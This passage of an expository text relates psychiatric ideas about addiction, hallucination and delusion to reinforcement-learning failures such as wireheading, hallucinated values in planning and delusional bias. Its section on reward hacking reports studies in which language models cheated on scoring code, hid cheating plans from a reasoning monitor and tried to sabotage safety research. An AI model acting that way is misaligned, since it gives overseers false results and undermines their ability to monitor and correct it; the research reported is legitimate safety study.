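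Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values rise without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. In one variant, each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, so the guaranteed rises in the robot's estimate would add up to at most 1 point, even over a million visits. The model's bigger problem is what happens when the drug stops. If the near socket goes dead after 1,000 visits, ordinary negative errors lower the robot's estimate of its value from 10.77 to below 1.8 in 17 visits. But human addicts can relapse after years without the drug, and Redish acknowledged that such simple decay is a poor account of how learned behaviour fades and returns.

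### What the animal experiments found

Kamin's blocking effect provides a clear test of the model. Rats normally learn little about a second cue when the first already predicts the reward. Under the model, a drug always produces a prediction error, so rats should learn about the second cue as well. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking still occurred.

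Cocaine may not have been the best drug for the test. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but tends to inhibit the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases their brief bursts of activity. They trained rats for ten days with one cue and four days with a second, using either food or nicotine as the reward. The rats could then press a lever to switch on the second cue. With food, the rats showed ordinary blocking. They made 69% of their presses on that lever if the second cue had been the only useful predictor, but 59% if the first cue had already predicted the food. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, so the first cue made no apparent difference.

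However, rats that had learned nothing would score 50%, and neither nicotine figure was clearly above that. Blocking can't be detected when there is hardly any learning to block. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These rats' share of presses fell from 91% for the first cue to 74% for the second, which was not a significant drop, while the share for the eight strongest responders to food fell from 92% to 66%. The groups are too small to show that the two drops differ.

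Redish (2021) reads the result more favourably in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, writing that most of the rats showed normal blocking for nicotine and that the high responders did not, "exactly as predicted". But the published figures don't show normal blocking in the nicotine group as a whole. His wider point may still be right, because most people and animals that take a drug never become addicted, so an average over all of them could hide a mechanism that operates only in a few.

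Another experiment, by Katherine Marks and colleagues in 2010, conflicted with the model. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, any dose should produce a positive error and make the remaining lever more valuable. Instead, the rats pressed it less, as they would for a natural reward that was smaller than expected.

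Redish also predicted that experienced users would show two surges of dopamine, one in response to the cue that predicts the drug and one in response to the drug itself. With a natural reward, the response moves from the reward to the cue, but a drug should keep producing its own surge. Researchers have since observed both surges, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. This only partly supports the model, which has a single error signal.

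The most direct test came twenty years after the model. If the error from a drug never disappears, dopamine neurons should respond more and more strongly to cues for the drug, but not to other cues. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, taught rats that one tone meant sugar water, another meant an infusion of the opioid remifentanil and a third meant nothing. The rats worked harder for the opioid than for the sugar water, yet the 21 dopamine neurons in the main comparison responded about equally to the opioid and sugar tones. Responses to the sugar tone, and even to the meaningless one, were stronger in these rats than in rats that had never had the opioid.

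A second experiment compared plain water with water plus the opioid remifentanil and also found no special response to the drug cue. Remifentanil acted over tens of seconds rather than in a sharp burst, so these results may not extend to every drug. But they suggest that a drug can make an animal's dopamine system more responsive in general without making it especially responsive to the drug.

Choices between rewards are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a drug's value keeps rising. Serge Ahmed's laboratory found in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007) that rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, even though cocaine raises dopamine much more. Redish explains that the preference depends on the test. Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin when the number of presses required keeps rising, but they choose saccharin when both are on offer. He thinks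 the first test probably measures habit and the second planning. A minority of rats favor cocaine in both tests.

### Other ways to become addicted

By 2008 Redish and his colleagues saw addiction as a symptom with several possible causes. An agent might overvalue a drug because of the dopamine surge it produces, but it might also form habits too quickly, expect the wrong consequences or give too little weight to future rewards. This list is more useful to engineers than the 2004 equation alone, because a machine can have any of these faults without a drug, and each needs a different repair.

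In their model of gambling, the agent has to work out for itself which situations count as the same, as animals do, whereas agents in most simulations receive a fixed set of states. Wins raise the value of a situation, and losses lead the agent to put the situation in a new category. Suppose the robot visits a socket that gives 1 point half the time. If it decides after each failure that this must have been a different kind of socket, its estimate for the original kind will approach 1 instead of 0.5. Redish connects this with gamblers who explain away their losses.

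*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) describes a reward prediction error that can persist without a drug, so the model could apply to gambling, gaming or smartphone use. A successor representation stores which states an agent can expect to visit later if it keeps behaving as it does now. In the model, this record is compressed and stops adapting. When the agent later resists temptation, the outdated record produces a large positive error each time the agent reaches the reward, and the error doesn't fade with practice. The model could also apply to an artificial agent whose designers freeze part of its network and then train it to behave differently. The designers could check for this problem by recording whether a fully predictable reward still produces positive errors.

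Persistent prediction errors don't always make values grow. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) compares Redish's drug error to the effect of unpredictable rewards, which also cause persistent prediction errors. The resemblance is limited in ordinary temporal-difference learning, because a socket that gives a reward half the time produces errors of about +0.5 and −0.5. These cancel on average, so the socket's estimated value fluctuates but doesn't climb. The review adds that a motivational account is needed to explain the behaviour.

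Engineers already knew one way that an agent's value estimates can become too high. A Q-learning agent updates each estimate using the highest estimate available in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The higher estimate is 0.5 three times in four and −0.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt drew on statistics rather than addiction research to propose a remedy, which uses one set of estimates to pick the action and another to evaluate it.

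### A drug in the game of Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to turn Redish's theory into an experiment on a machine. They hoped to show that wireheading could develop in an agent as addiction does in a person. The experiment was a first test of the research agenda they had set out earlier that year.

In Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. The snake grows when it eats a seed and dies when it hits a wall or its own body, so the game gets harder as the snake gets longer. Behzadan and colleagues used an 8 × 8 grid and a snake that started 4 squares long. The board always held one seed and one "drug" in random places. A seed gave 20 points and added 1 square to the snake. A drug gave k times as many points and added u squares.

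They define addictive behaviour as compulsive pursuit of short-term reward that defeats the core objective of maximising total reward over time. In their formal definition, eating the drug leaves the snake in a state with a lower value than eating the seed would, but the snake still assigns a higher total value to eating the drug.

To find out when this must happen, they compare a drug now with a seed now. Let V be the value of the state after eating the seed, and suppose that eating the drug divides this value by some number l greater than 1. The agent prefers the drug if

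20k + γV/l > 20 + γV

The harm from the drug is greatest when l is very large and the future after eating it is worth almost nothing. The agent is then certain to prefer the drug only if the extra 20(k − 1) points exceed γV. A full board has 64 squares and the snake starts with 4 of them, so it can eat at most 60 seeds, which puts an upper limit of 20 × 60 on V. This gives the first condition:

(k − 1)/γ > 60

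The second condition is k/u < 1, which means that drugs earn fewer points than seeds over a whole game. Filling the 60 free squares by eating seeds earns 1,200 points. If a drug is worth six times as many points as a seed but adds eight squares, filling the board with drugs earns about 900.

Behzadan and colleagues ran three experiments using a table of Q-values and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. They trained each kind of agent 20 times and tested it 100 times.

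| Experiment | k | u | (k − 1)/γ, which should exceed 60 | k/u, which should be below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or growth from the drug | 0 | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Small drug reward | 1.5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Large drug reward | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.75 |

The third experiment doesn't meet the first condition, although they state that it meets both. With γ = 0.9, k − 1 would have to exceed 54, so k would have to exceed 55, and they used 6. Even under a more generous calculation, k would have to exceed 10, because later seeds count for less and a snake that ate one on every move forever would have a discounted value of only 10 seeds.

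This error doesn't rule out addictive behaviour in the experiment, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A more realistic snake might eat a seed every five moves. If it never crashed, its future after eating one would be worth about 32 points to an agent with γ = 0.9. Eating a seed now and continuing this way would be worth about 49 points. The large drug gives 120 points immediately, so this agent should eat it even if doing so killed the snake.

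But the same calculation exposes a problem with the definition, because eating the drug is the correct choice by the agent's own measure. Nothing has corrupted its values or its learning, and it fails only when judged by the undiscounted score for the whole game. The robot with γ = 0.4 made the same kind of choice when it took the near socket. Such choices are closer to the theory that addicts discount the future too steeply than to Redish's theory that a drug corrupts the prediction error.

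The experiment does not include Redish's mechanism. Behzadan and colleagues describe an error that no change in value can cancel, but their drug is only a larger ordinary reward. Once the agent expects 120 points, receiving 120 points produces no error, and the value stops rising. A faithful version would give the drug and the seed the same reward, but keep the error at or above some positive D whenever the snake ate the drug. The value of eating the drug should then keep rising with every dose, which the researchers could check in the table.

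The results don't show much sign of compulsion either. Agents in the drug-free condition scored significantly higher, while those in the other two conditions settled into mediocre play. Agents in those two conditions ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, and an agent that didn't distinguish between the two items would also eat about equal numbers of each. When a drug gives six times the reward of a seed, an agent that had learned to pursue drugs should show a clear preference for them.

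Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents had become stuck in a balanced but poor policy, which more exploration could fix. The drug also makes the game harder even when the agent eats it by accident. Two large drugs take the snake from 4 squares to 20, almost a third of the board, and a longer snake is more likely to hit itself. In the comparison condition, the drug item added no length, so the lower scores could come from growth alone. A drug that added eight squares but gave no reward would have separated the effects of accidental eating from those of pursuit.

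### Wireheading and reward hacking

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which animals worked to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires, even when this meant giving up other rewards. An artificial agent would do something similar if it could overwrite the number that records its reward. The Snake agent cannot do this, because it can only eat what its designers put on the board and receives exactly the points they chose to give.

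Reward hacking is broader and covers any way of earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended, including the cleaning robot's trick. Schulz and Dayan note that drugs hijack the brain's normal signals about reward, and that some of the resulting problems resemble those of an agent with the wrong objective. But an agent that hacks its reward can have perfectly accurate values, since it expects a large reward and gets one, whereas in Redish's model of addiction the values rise above any reward the agent receives.

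Studies of language models in 2025 mostly found the first pattern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. When asked to make a program faster, o3 searched the scoring system for the correct answer and returned that. METR thought the rate might be higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the whole scoring function. A misspecified reward is enough to explain this, because a model that can see how to exploit the scoring can get points more easily that way than by doing the work.

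In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model as it learned to cheat. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it found ways to pass them without solving the problem. It often stated the plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised this reasoning during training, the model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. It could avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out, which explains the concealment without any appeal to addiction, although a person with an addiction may also conceal it.

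Another result from that year is harder for either theory to explain. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that they knew it could cheat on. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests, including by trying to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases. A wrong reward explains why the model cheated, and a runaway value might explain why it kept cheating, but neither explains why one sentence in the instructions changed what else it learned.

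Under Redish's addiction model, training should keep strengthening a hack even after the agent fully expects the payoff, whereas a merely wrong reward should stop strengthening it at that point. One common way to train language models rules out this continued strengthening. The language model makes several attempts at a problem, and the training method scores each attempt against the group's average. If every attempt uses the hack and earns 1 point, the average is 1 and there is no error to learn from. Engineers who use a separate network to predict rewards could test for Redish's pattern by checking whether its predictions keep rising above the rewards the agent receives.

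Persistence alone would not be good evidence for Redish's model. The model predicts that added penalties will reduce the use of a hack less once it is well practised, but ordinary training can produce the same result. An agent that uses a hack 999 times in 1,000 rarely tries an honest solution, so it has few chances to learn that honest solutions now earn more reward.

Research on addiction also offers a more practical test that doesn't depend on the 2004 equation. Redish describes how psychologists separate habit from planning. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then pair the food with a drug that causes nausea. A rat that plans stops pressing, while a rat that acts from habit continues. An engineer could tell a coding model that its tests are broken and that nobody will use the score, then see whether it still tries to cheat. If it stops, it was probably cheating for the score,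 and the engineer should fix the scoring. If it continues, cheating may have become a habit, and fixing the scoring would not remove it without further training.

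## Hallucination and delusion in agents that plan

An agent that plans can drop a habit as soon as it learns that the reward is gone. But planning depends on a model of the world, and a learned model can include places that don't exist and routes that lead nowhere. Engineers call these errors hallucinations and delusions. They mostly borrowed only the terms from psychiatry, but in one case they also borrowed part of the remedy.

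### What clinicians mean by the words

A hallucination is something that a person perceives without a matching stimulus in the outside world, such as a voice in a silent room. This is roughly the definition in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*. A delusion is a belief, and the DSM defines it by how fixed it is: the person keeps the belief in the face of evidence against it. Confabulation mostly concerns memory. Someone who confabulates gives a false account without intending to deceive, often after brain damage has left a gap in what they remember. A man who has spent a month in hospital may explain that he went to the office yesterday. (Many researchers think this word also fits the false statements of language models better than "hallucination" does.)

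The robot at the junction could have a version of each. It would hallucinate if it registered a socket where its camera showed a bare wall. It would have something like a delusion if it still expected 2 points from the far socket after a thousand visits had earned it nothing. It would confabulate if it filled a gap in its records with a visit it never made. An engineer would look for the first fault in how the robot interprets its camera, the second in how it learns, and the third in what it stores.

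### When expectation outweighs evidence

One influential account of hallucinations treats perception as a compromise. The brain expects something, receives evidence from the senses, and combines the two according to how reliable each one seems. The measure of reliability is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. If the expectation is μ with precision p, and the evidence is s with precision q, the resulting estimate is

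x = (pμ + qs)/(p + q)

Suppose a person expects a tone (1) but there is silence (0). If the expectation has a precision of 1 and the evidence a precision of 4, the estimate is 1/5 = 0.2, and the person concludes there was probably no tone. If the precisions are 9 and 1, the estimate is 0.9, and the person hears a tone despite the silence.

The same formula can be written as a learning rule:

x = μ + α(s − μ), where α = q/(p + q)

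The learning rate α is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Adams and colleagues also make this connection, noting that uncertainty helps set how far a prediction error changes a belief. On this account, a person who hallucinates and Mainen's depressed patient both give too little weight to surprises.

An expectation can become too strong through ordinary learning. Suppose the person again starts with precisions of 1 and 4, then hears ten clear tones in a row. If they assume that nothing about the situation will change, each tone adds 4 to the precision of the expectation, which rises to 41. The next silence gives an estimate of 41/45, or about 0.91. The estimate falls below a half only after 11 silent trials in a row.

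*Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes two ways to arrive at the same false percept. The expectation may be too precise, or the brain may give too little precision to the silence that contradicts it. In the example, raising the precision of the expectation from 1 to 36 gives an estimate of 0.9, and so does cutting the precision of the evidence from 4 to 1/9. The person should be much surer in the first case, because the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the two precisions, which is 40 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second.

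### Teaching people to hear a tone

Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett tested the strong-expectation account in 2017. They recruited four groups, divided by whether people heard voices and whether they had sought treatment. This let them separate hallucination from illness, because some people regularly hear voices but never see a psychiatrist.

*Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the procedure, in which participants took a hearing test and then completed 12 blocks of 30 trials. On each trial they saw a checkerboard, usually with a faint tone, and pressed a button to indicate whether they had heard one, holding it longer if they felt more confident. The researchers left out the tone more often as the blocks went on. All participants confidently reported some tones that the researchers had not played, but people with a history of hallucinations did so much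 more often. The researchers then fitted a model with three levels of belief to the responses and, based on the fit, attributed the difference to a heavier reliance on prior beliefs.

The idea of the task dates from the 1940s, when the psychologist Douglas Ellson induced hallucinations by conditioning. More recent results mostly agree with those of 2017. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* cites a study by Kafadar and colleagues that found stronger conditioned hallucinations in people at high risk of psychosis. However, participants who have learned that the checkerboard goes with a tone may press "yes" without hearing one, because it seems the more likely answer. The confidence ratings only partly guard against this.

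Researchers also disagree about where the expectation comes from. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* notes that in some studies, people prone to hallucinations seemed generally to expect speech in noise, but were not especially sensitive to expectations the experimenter had taught them. Such people might hear a voice in the hum of a fan and still perform normally on tests with tones and checkerboards.

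Adams and colleagues propose the opposite imbalance for schizophrenia, in which high-level beliefs are too weak and sensory evidence counts for too much. They illustrate it with two jars of beads, one 85% green and the other 85% red. Someone draws 25 beads, perhaps swapping the jars along the way. In their example sequence, a sensible observer would conclude that the jar had changed twice. An observer who wrongly believed that the jars were 99.9% pure would infer eight changes, one for every change of colour. A person who treats every unexpected observation as a sign that something has changed may start to see significance in coincidences, and Adams and colleagues suggest that delusions can grow from this.

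Both accounts could be right if they apply to different levels of the brain's model, or to different symptoms. But they don't give an engineer one setting to copy, because one account predicts trouble in a machine that relies too much on its expectations, and the other in a machine that relies too little.

### What Mainen said about hallucinating machines

Mainen said much less about hallucinations than about depression. The Next Web quotes him as saying that both appear to depend on serotonin, and suggesting that a machine with an equivalent of serotonin might be vulnerable to both. Vice quotes him on how serotonin helps suppress outdated beliefs, but that passage is about depression. Neither account describes how a machine would come to hallucinate. The explanation in Gulf News, that the brain may neglect sensory details and make things up from its expectations, comes from Tom Chivers,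 who wrote the article.

Mainen's account lacks a mechanism, and it is hard to supply one. He holds that psilocybin loosens old beliefs, so if hallucinations come from expectations that are too strong, the drug should make them rarer. Yet it is well known for causing them. Psychedelic visions may have a different origin from the voices that patients hear, in which case serotonin would not explain both.

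The strong-expectation account has a close counterpart in engineering, though it is not a failure of reinforcement learning. Many robots and aircraft estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a sensor reading using the formula above. Suppose a robot predicts its position by counting turns of its wheels. If its designers underestimate how much the wheels slip, the filter treats the prediction as more precise than it is and gives the sensor less and less weight. The robot may then place itself in front of a socket while its sensor indicates an empty corridor. Aerospace engineers discovered this problem in the 1960s without drawing on psychiatry, and called it divergence. A common remedy is to add uncertainty to the predictions so that the filter always gives the sensor some weight.

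### Values copied from places that don't exist

In reinforcement learning, "hallucination" usually refers to planning. Richard Sutton's Dyna method, introduced in 1990, lets an agent learn from imagined moves as well as real ones. After each real move, the agent updates its value estimates and trains its model of the world. It then picks a previously visited state and an action, uses the model to generate the next state and reward, and updates its value estimates as though the move were real. The agent therefore needs less real experience, which is slow and expensive for a robot to collect.

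Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, show how planning with a learned model can go wrong. Their test world, BorderWorld, is a room with a goal worth 1 point and a border that the agent can't enter. Almost everywhere in the room, moving west reduces the agent's first coordinate by 1. A neural network that learns this pattern is likely to apply it beside the border too and predict that the agent will step into the border.

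The agent has never been inside the border, so its values for those squares are arbitrary. They depend on the values the agent started with and on how the network generalises. Suppose an imagined square has a value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward on the way, the target for moving west from the last real square is

0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The agent now values one square at 5. No real move in a room with a single 1-point goal can be worth more than 1, so the agent prefers to push against the wall. Real experience can't correct the value of 5, because the agent can never reach that square.

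Real experience does lower the value of pushing, but only slowly. When the robot pushes against the wall, it stays where it is and gets nothing. The real target is therefore 0.9 times the value of its present square, which the imagined moves have already inflated. If a share k of the updates for this action are imagined and the rest are real, the average estimate Q settles where

k(4.5 − Q) + (1 − k)(0.9Q − Q) = 0

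| Share of updates that are imagined | Estimated value of pushing against the wall |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 4.45 |
| 1 in 2 | 4.09 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.37 |
| 1 in 36 | 1.00 |

Even if nine updates in ten are real, the robot values the wall more than twice as much as the goal. To bring the wall's value down to 1, it would have to make 35 real updates for every imagined one, which would defeat the purpose of Dyna.

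Aminmansour and colleagues state the general problem as the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, which holds that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states impedes learning. It also applies to states that exist but the agent has rarely visited, because their values may be almost as arbitrary. They compare methods that run the model forwards or backwards, with updates that span one step or several. A method that runs the model forwards one step at a time may eventually correct the error, since it may also simulate moves from the border back into the room, and these lower the border's value. Updates over several steps change only the value of the real starting state, so the border keeps its false value.

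The paper's own method runs the model backwards over several steps. Given a state the agent has really visited, the model generates an earlier state and action that could have led there. The agent then updates the imagined state's value towards the value of the real one. If the imagined state doesn't exist, the agent has only assigned a value to a place it will never visit. In BorderWorld and three standard test problems, this method worked better with an imperfect model than the others.

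Planning with a backward model has drawbacks too. In a neural network, changing the value of an imagined state can also change the values of real states that share its weights. A backward model also depends on how the agent behaves, because the most likely way into a room depends on which door the agent normally uses. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this dependence by collecting the model's training data under a fixed policy.

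Only the name here comes from psychiatry. The hypothesis follows from the update rule, and Erin Talvitie, a co-author, had already used the word in 2014 for "Hallucinated Replay", a method that trains a model on its own imperfect predictions. The mechanism also doesn't match the clinical account well. The robot's expectations have corrupted its values without affecting its perception. Its camera may show the wall clearly, and its estimate of its position may be correct.

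Confabulation is a better comparison. Dyna learns from imagined events in the same way as from real ones. Psychologists call the ability to distinguish memories of real events from imagined ones reality monitoring, and one explanation of confabulation is that this ability fails. That explanation would have suggested a sensible repair, which is to keep track of which states are real and let only those pass on their values. The strong-expectation account suggests giving real evidence more weight, but the table shows that this achieves little until nearly all the updates are real.

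### Targets that an agent can't reach

Other planning agents set themselves distant goals and work out how to reach them, as a traveller might first choose a city to change trains in. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) call these goals targets and the network that proposes them the generator. They study what happens when a generator proposes a target the agent can't reach.

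The main test is a grid game in which the player must avoid lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. Some proposed targets are impossible anywhere in the game, such as a picture of the grid with no player in it. Others are possible situations that the agent can no longer reach. The player can't drop an item, so once it has the sword, every situation without the sword is out of reach. An agent that holds both items may still plan to reach the monster through a square where it holds neither.

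In one experiment, about 3% of the generator's targets were impossible and about 5% were real but unreachable, so the agent could not reach about 8% in total. An agent usually considers many targets, and if it considers 20 at this rate, there is an 81% chance that at least one is unreachable. An agent that overrates such targets will tend to choose them, so it can choose them much more often than the generator proposes them. When an agent plans a chain of targets, one unreachable link can spoil the whole plan. At the same rate, about a third of five-link chains would contain one.

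Zhao and colleagues leave the generator alone and add a separate evaluator, which estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target g from a state s. It learns by the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state. The distance is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the game ends somewhere else. Suppose that all the estimates start at 5 and each update replaces the old estimate completely. For a reachable target, the state next to it gets 1 + 0 = 1, then the state before that gets 2, and correct distances spread outwards. An impossible target has no state with a distance of 0, so the estimates rise to 6, then 7, and keep on rising. In practice, the evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit of 16, and the agent can reject a target that it is unlikely to reach in time.

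The evaluator also has to learn from suitable examples. A common training method takes a state that the agent happened to reach and treats it as if it had been the target. This produces plenty of data, but only about targets that the agent reached, so an evaluator trained on nothing else may wrongly accept an impossible target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which restates the method, warns that such an evaluator would be futile and that more training of the same kind would not fix it.

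Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the training targets from the same run of the game, a quarter from other runs, and a quarter from the generator itself. Targets from other runs train the evaluator to recognize real situations that are out of reach. For example, if the agent picked up the shield first in an old run and the sword first in a new one, it can no longer reach the old situation of having only the shield.

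Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds of planning agent on 50 versions of the game and tested them on new versions with more or less lava. With the evaluator, the agents adopted fewer unreachable targets and did better in the new versions. The researchers also attached the evaluator to a Dyna agent, where it rejected imagined next states that the agent could not reach in one step. Jafferjee and colleagues had already shown that such rejections help when an all-knowing oracle makes them. The learned evaluator also improved performance significantly, without an oracle.

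Clinical ideas contributed more to work on this failure than to work on the others in this section. Zhao and colleagues credit their design to the view that one system in the human brain produces ideas and another evaluates beliefs and rejects unworkable ideas. They cite a 2009 article on delusions by the psychiatrists Kiran and Chaudhury.

The idea resembles the two-factor theory of delusions, developed by the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues. Patients who believe that an impostor has replaced a close relative seem to lack the usual emotional response to familiar faces. Some people with damage to the frontal lobes also lack this response but don't form the belief. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that a delusion requires two faults, one that produces a strange idea and another that prevents the person from rejecting it. Similarly, in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues,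 both versions of an agent receive strange proposals, but the version with a working evaluator acts on fewer of them.

Engineers already knew, without help from psychiatry, that generators make mistakes, and some earlier planners estimated whether a target was reachable. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea of training on generated targets to Talvitie's work. The clinical theory gave them a reason to build the check as a separate part that could be added to many kinds of agent.

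It also draws attention to the opposite error, in which an evaluator is too strict and rejects targets that the agent could reach. Zhao and colleagues note that the agent may then turn to riskier targets. An engineer should therefore count the good plans that the evaluator rejects as well as the bad plans that it accepts.

### Choices that an agent can't combine

Delusional bias is a failure in Q-learning that doesn't require a model of the world. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identified it in 2018 in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. Each Q-learning update assumes that the agent will take the best available action in the next state. This is safe when the action values are stored in a table, because the agent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. When a network or a simpler formula computes the values, the choices depend on shared weights, so the updates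 may assume a combination of choices that no setting of the weights can produce.

The example has four junctions in a row, and at each one the agent can go on or stop. Going on leads to the next junction or, at the last one, earns 2 points. Stopping ends the run with no points, except at the first junction, where it earns 0.3 points and has a 10% chance of moving the agent straight to the last junction. Rewards are not discounted, so the best plan is to go on every time and collect 2 points.

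The agent calculates its values from just two weights, a and b:

| Junction | Value of going on | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8a | b |
| 2 | 0.8a | 0 |
| 3 | −a | 0 |
| 4 | −a | b |

The agent will go on at junction 2 only if a is positive, and at junction 3 only if a is negative, so it can never walk the whole row. The best it can do is stop at junction 1 and go on at junction 4 if it lands there. This is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points, and the agent could achieve it with a = −2 and b = 0.5.

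Q-learning doesn't find this solution. When a is negative, going on at junction 3 looks valuable, so the update raises the value of going on at junction 2. That value is 0.8a, so raising it increases a, which lowers the values at junctions 3 and 4, including the one that prompted the update. With an agent that explores half the time, a settles at about −0.235 and b at about 0.279. At junction 4, going on then seems to be worth 0.235 and stopping 0.279, although the actual value of going on is 2. The agent stops at both junctions and earns 0.3 points.

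This bias has a different cause from the overestimation that van Hasselt addressed, which comes from noise. More data doesn't help, and Lu and colleagues argue that a larger network doesn't remove the problem either, because any network of fixed size still can't produce some combinations of choices. The bias can also make training unstable, or produce an odd result that they call the discounting paradox. In an extreme example, an agent that ignores all future rewards during training would look short-sighted from its discount factor, but it learns a better policy than one that counts them in full, even when the test counts them in full.

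Lu and colleagues propose storing each value together with the choices it assumes. When the agent combines values, it discards any combination whose choices no single setting of its weights could produce. They prove that this removes the bias, but keeping track of the assumptions takes a lot of computation. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for deep networks that needs less computation. It penalises values that rely on incompatible choices and maintains several candidate networks at once.

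The agent's error resembles a delusion in that further evidence doesn't remove it. But a patient with a delusion keeps a belief that they could in principle give up, whereas this agent's estimates respond to every update and still can't settle on the best policy available to it. The name comes from psychiatry, but Lu and colleagues derived the problem from the mathematics of Q-learning. No clinical theory of delusion would have led an engineer to check whether one set of weights could produce all the choices in a plan.

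### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine an agent that can alter what it observes. Everything it receives from the world passes through a device, the delusion box, which the agent can program. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. They ask which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would reprogram it.

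A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use it, at the latest, when

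P > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent normally expects half the maximum reward, it will use the box once it is two-thirds sure the box exists. This is the same problem as wireheading.

An agent designed to achieve a particular goal can program the box to show that goal as achieved. An agent designed to predict its observations can make the box output something monotonous. Only an agent designed to seek knowledge has a reason to avoid using the box constantly, since it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

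Ring and Orseau themselves compare these agents to human drug users. They point out that the reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a human user, can still reason and receive information about the world, because it only has to change the reward and can leave the rest of its observations alone. The agents that seek goals or good predictions have to replace their observations and so blind themselves. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to the human case.

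Despite the name, none of these agents needs to be deluded. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box because it correctly believes that the box will raise its reward, and it knows what it has programmed the box to do. A patient who hears a voice usually has no such knowledge. The paper derives its results from the agents' goals, so it takes a name and a comparison from psychiatry but no hypothesis. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about an ideal agent taking control of its reward channel.

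The prediction-seeking agent is linked to theories of hallucination. Some neuroscientists propose that the brain works to minimise its prediction errors, and critics have asked why people don't then sit in dark rooms, where nothing surprising happens. The usual answer is that people have built-in expectations, such as being fed and warm, which a dark room would soon violate. An engineer who rewards an agent for accurate predictions needs a similar safeguard, or the agent may seek out monotony. But this problem comes from the agent's goal, whereas the strong-expectation account attributes hallucinations to a fault in how the brain weighs evidence.

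One response to the delusion box is to define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world, so that it gains nothing by altering its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach but acknowledges that it requires an accurate model. The paper gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. An agent that made this mistake would have a false belief, but it would be a delusion in the clinical sense only if the agent kept it after seeing the pistol fire.

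## Agents given several disorders on purpose

Most of the experiments described so far gave an agent one fault at a time. Some researchers have instead built agents that can have any of several disorders, depending on a few settings. This lets them compare disorders, combine them and test treatments. An obvious objection is that if researchers reward an agent for checking something repeatedly, they learn little about compulsions when it does so.

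### Separate streams for reward and punishment

Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019), in *A Story of Two Streams*, started from clinical findings such as that unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease learn better from bad outcomes than from good ones. They split Q-learning into two halves, one for rewards (r⁺) and one for punishments (r⁻):

Q⁺(s, a) ← λ₊Q⁺(s, a) + α(w₊r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a))

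Q⁻(s, a) ← λ₋Q⁻(s, a) + α(w₋r⁻ + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a))

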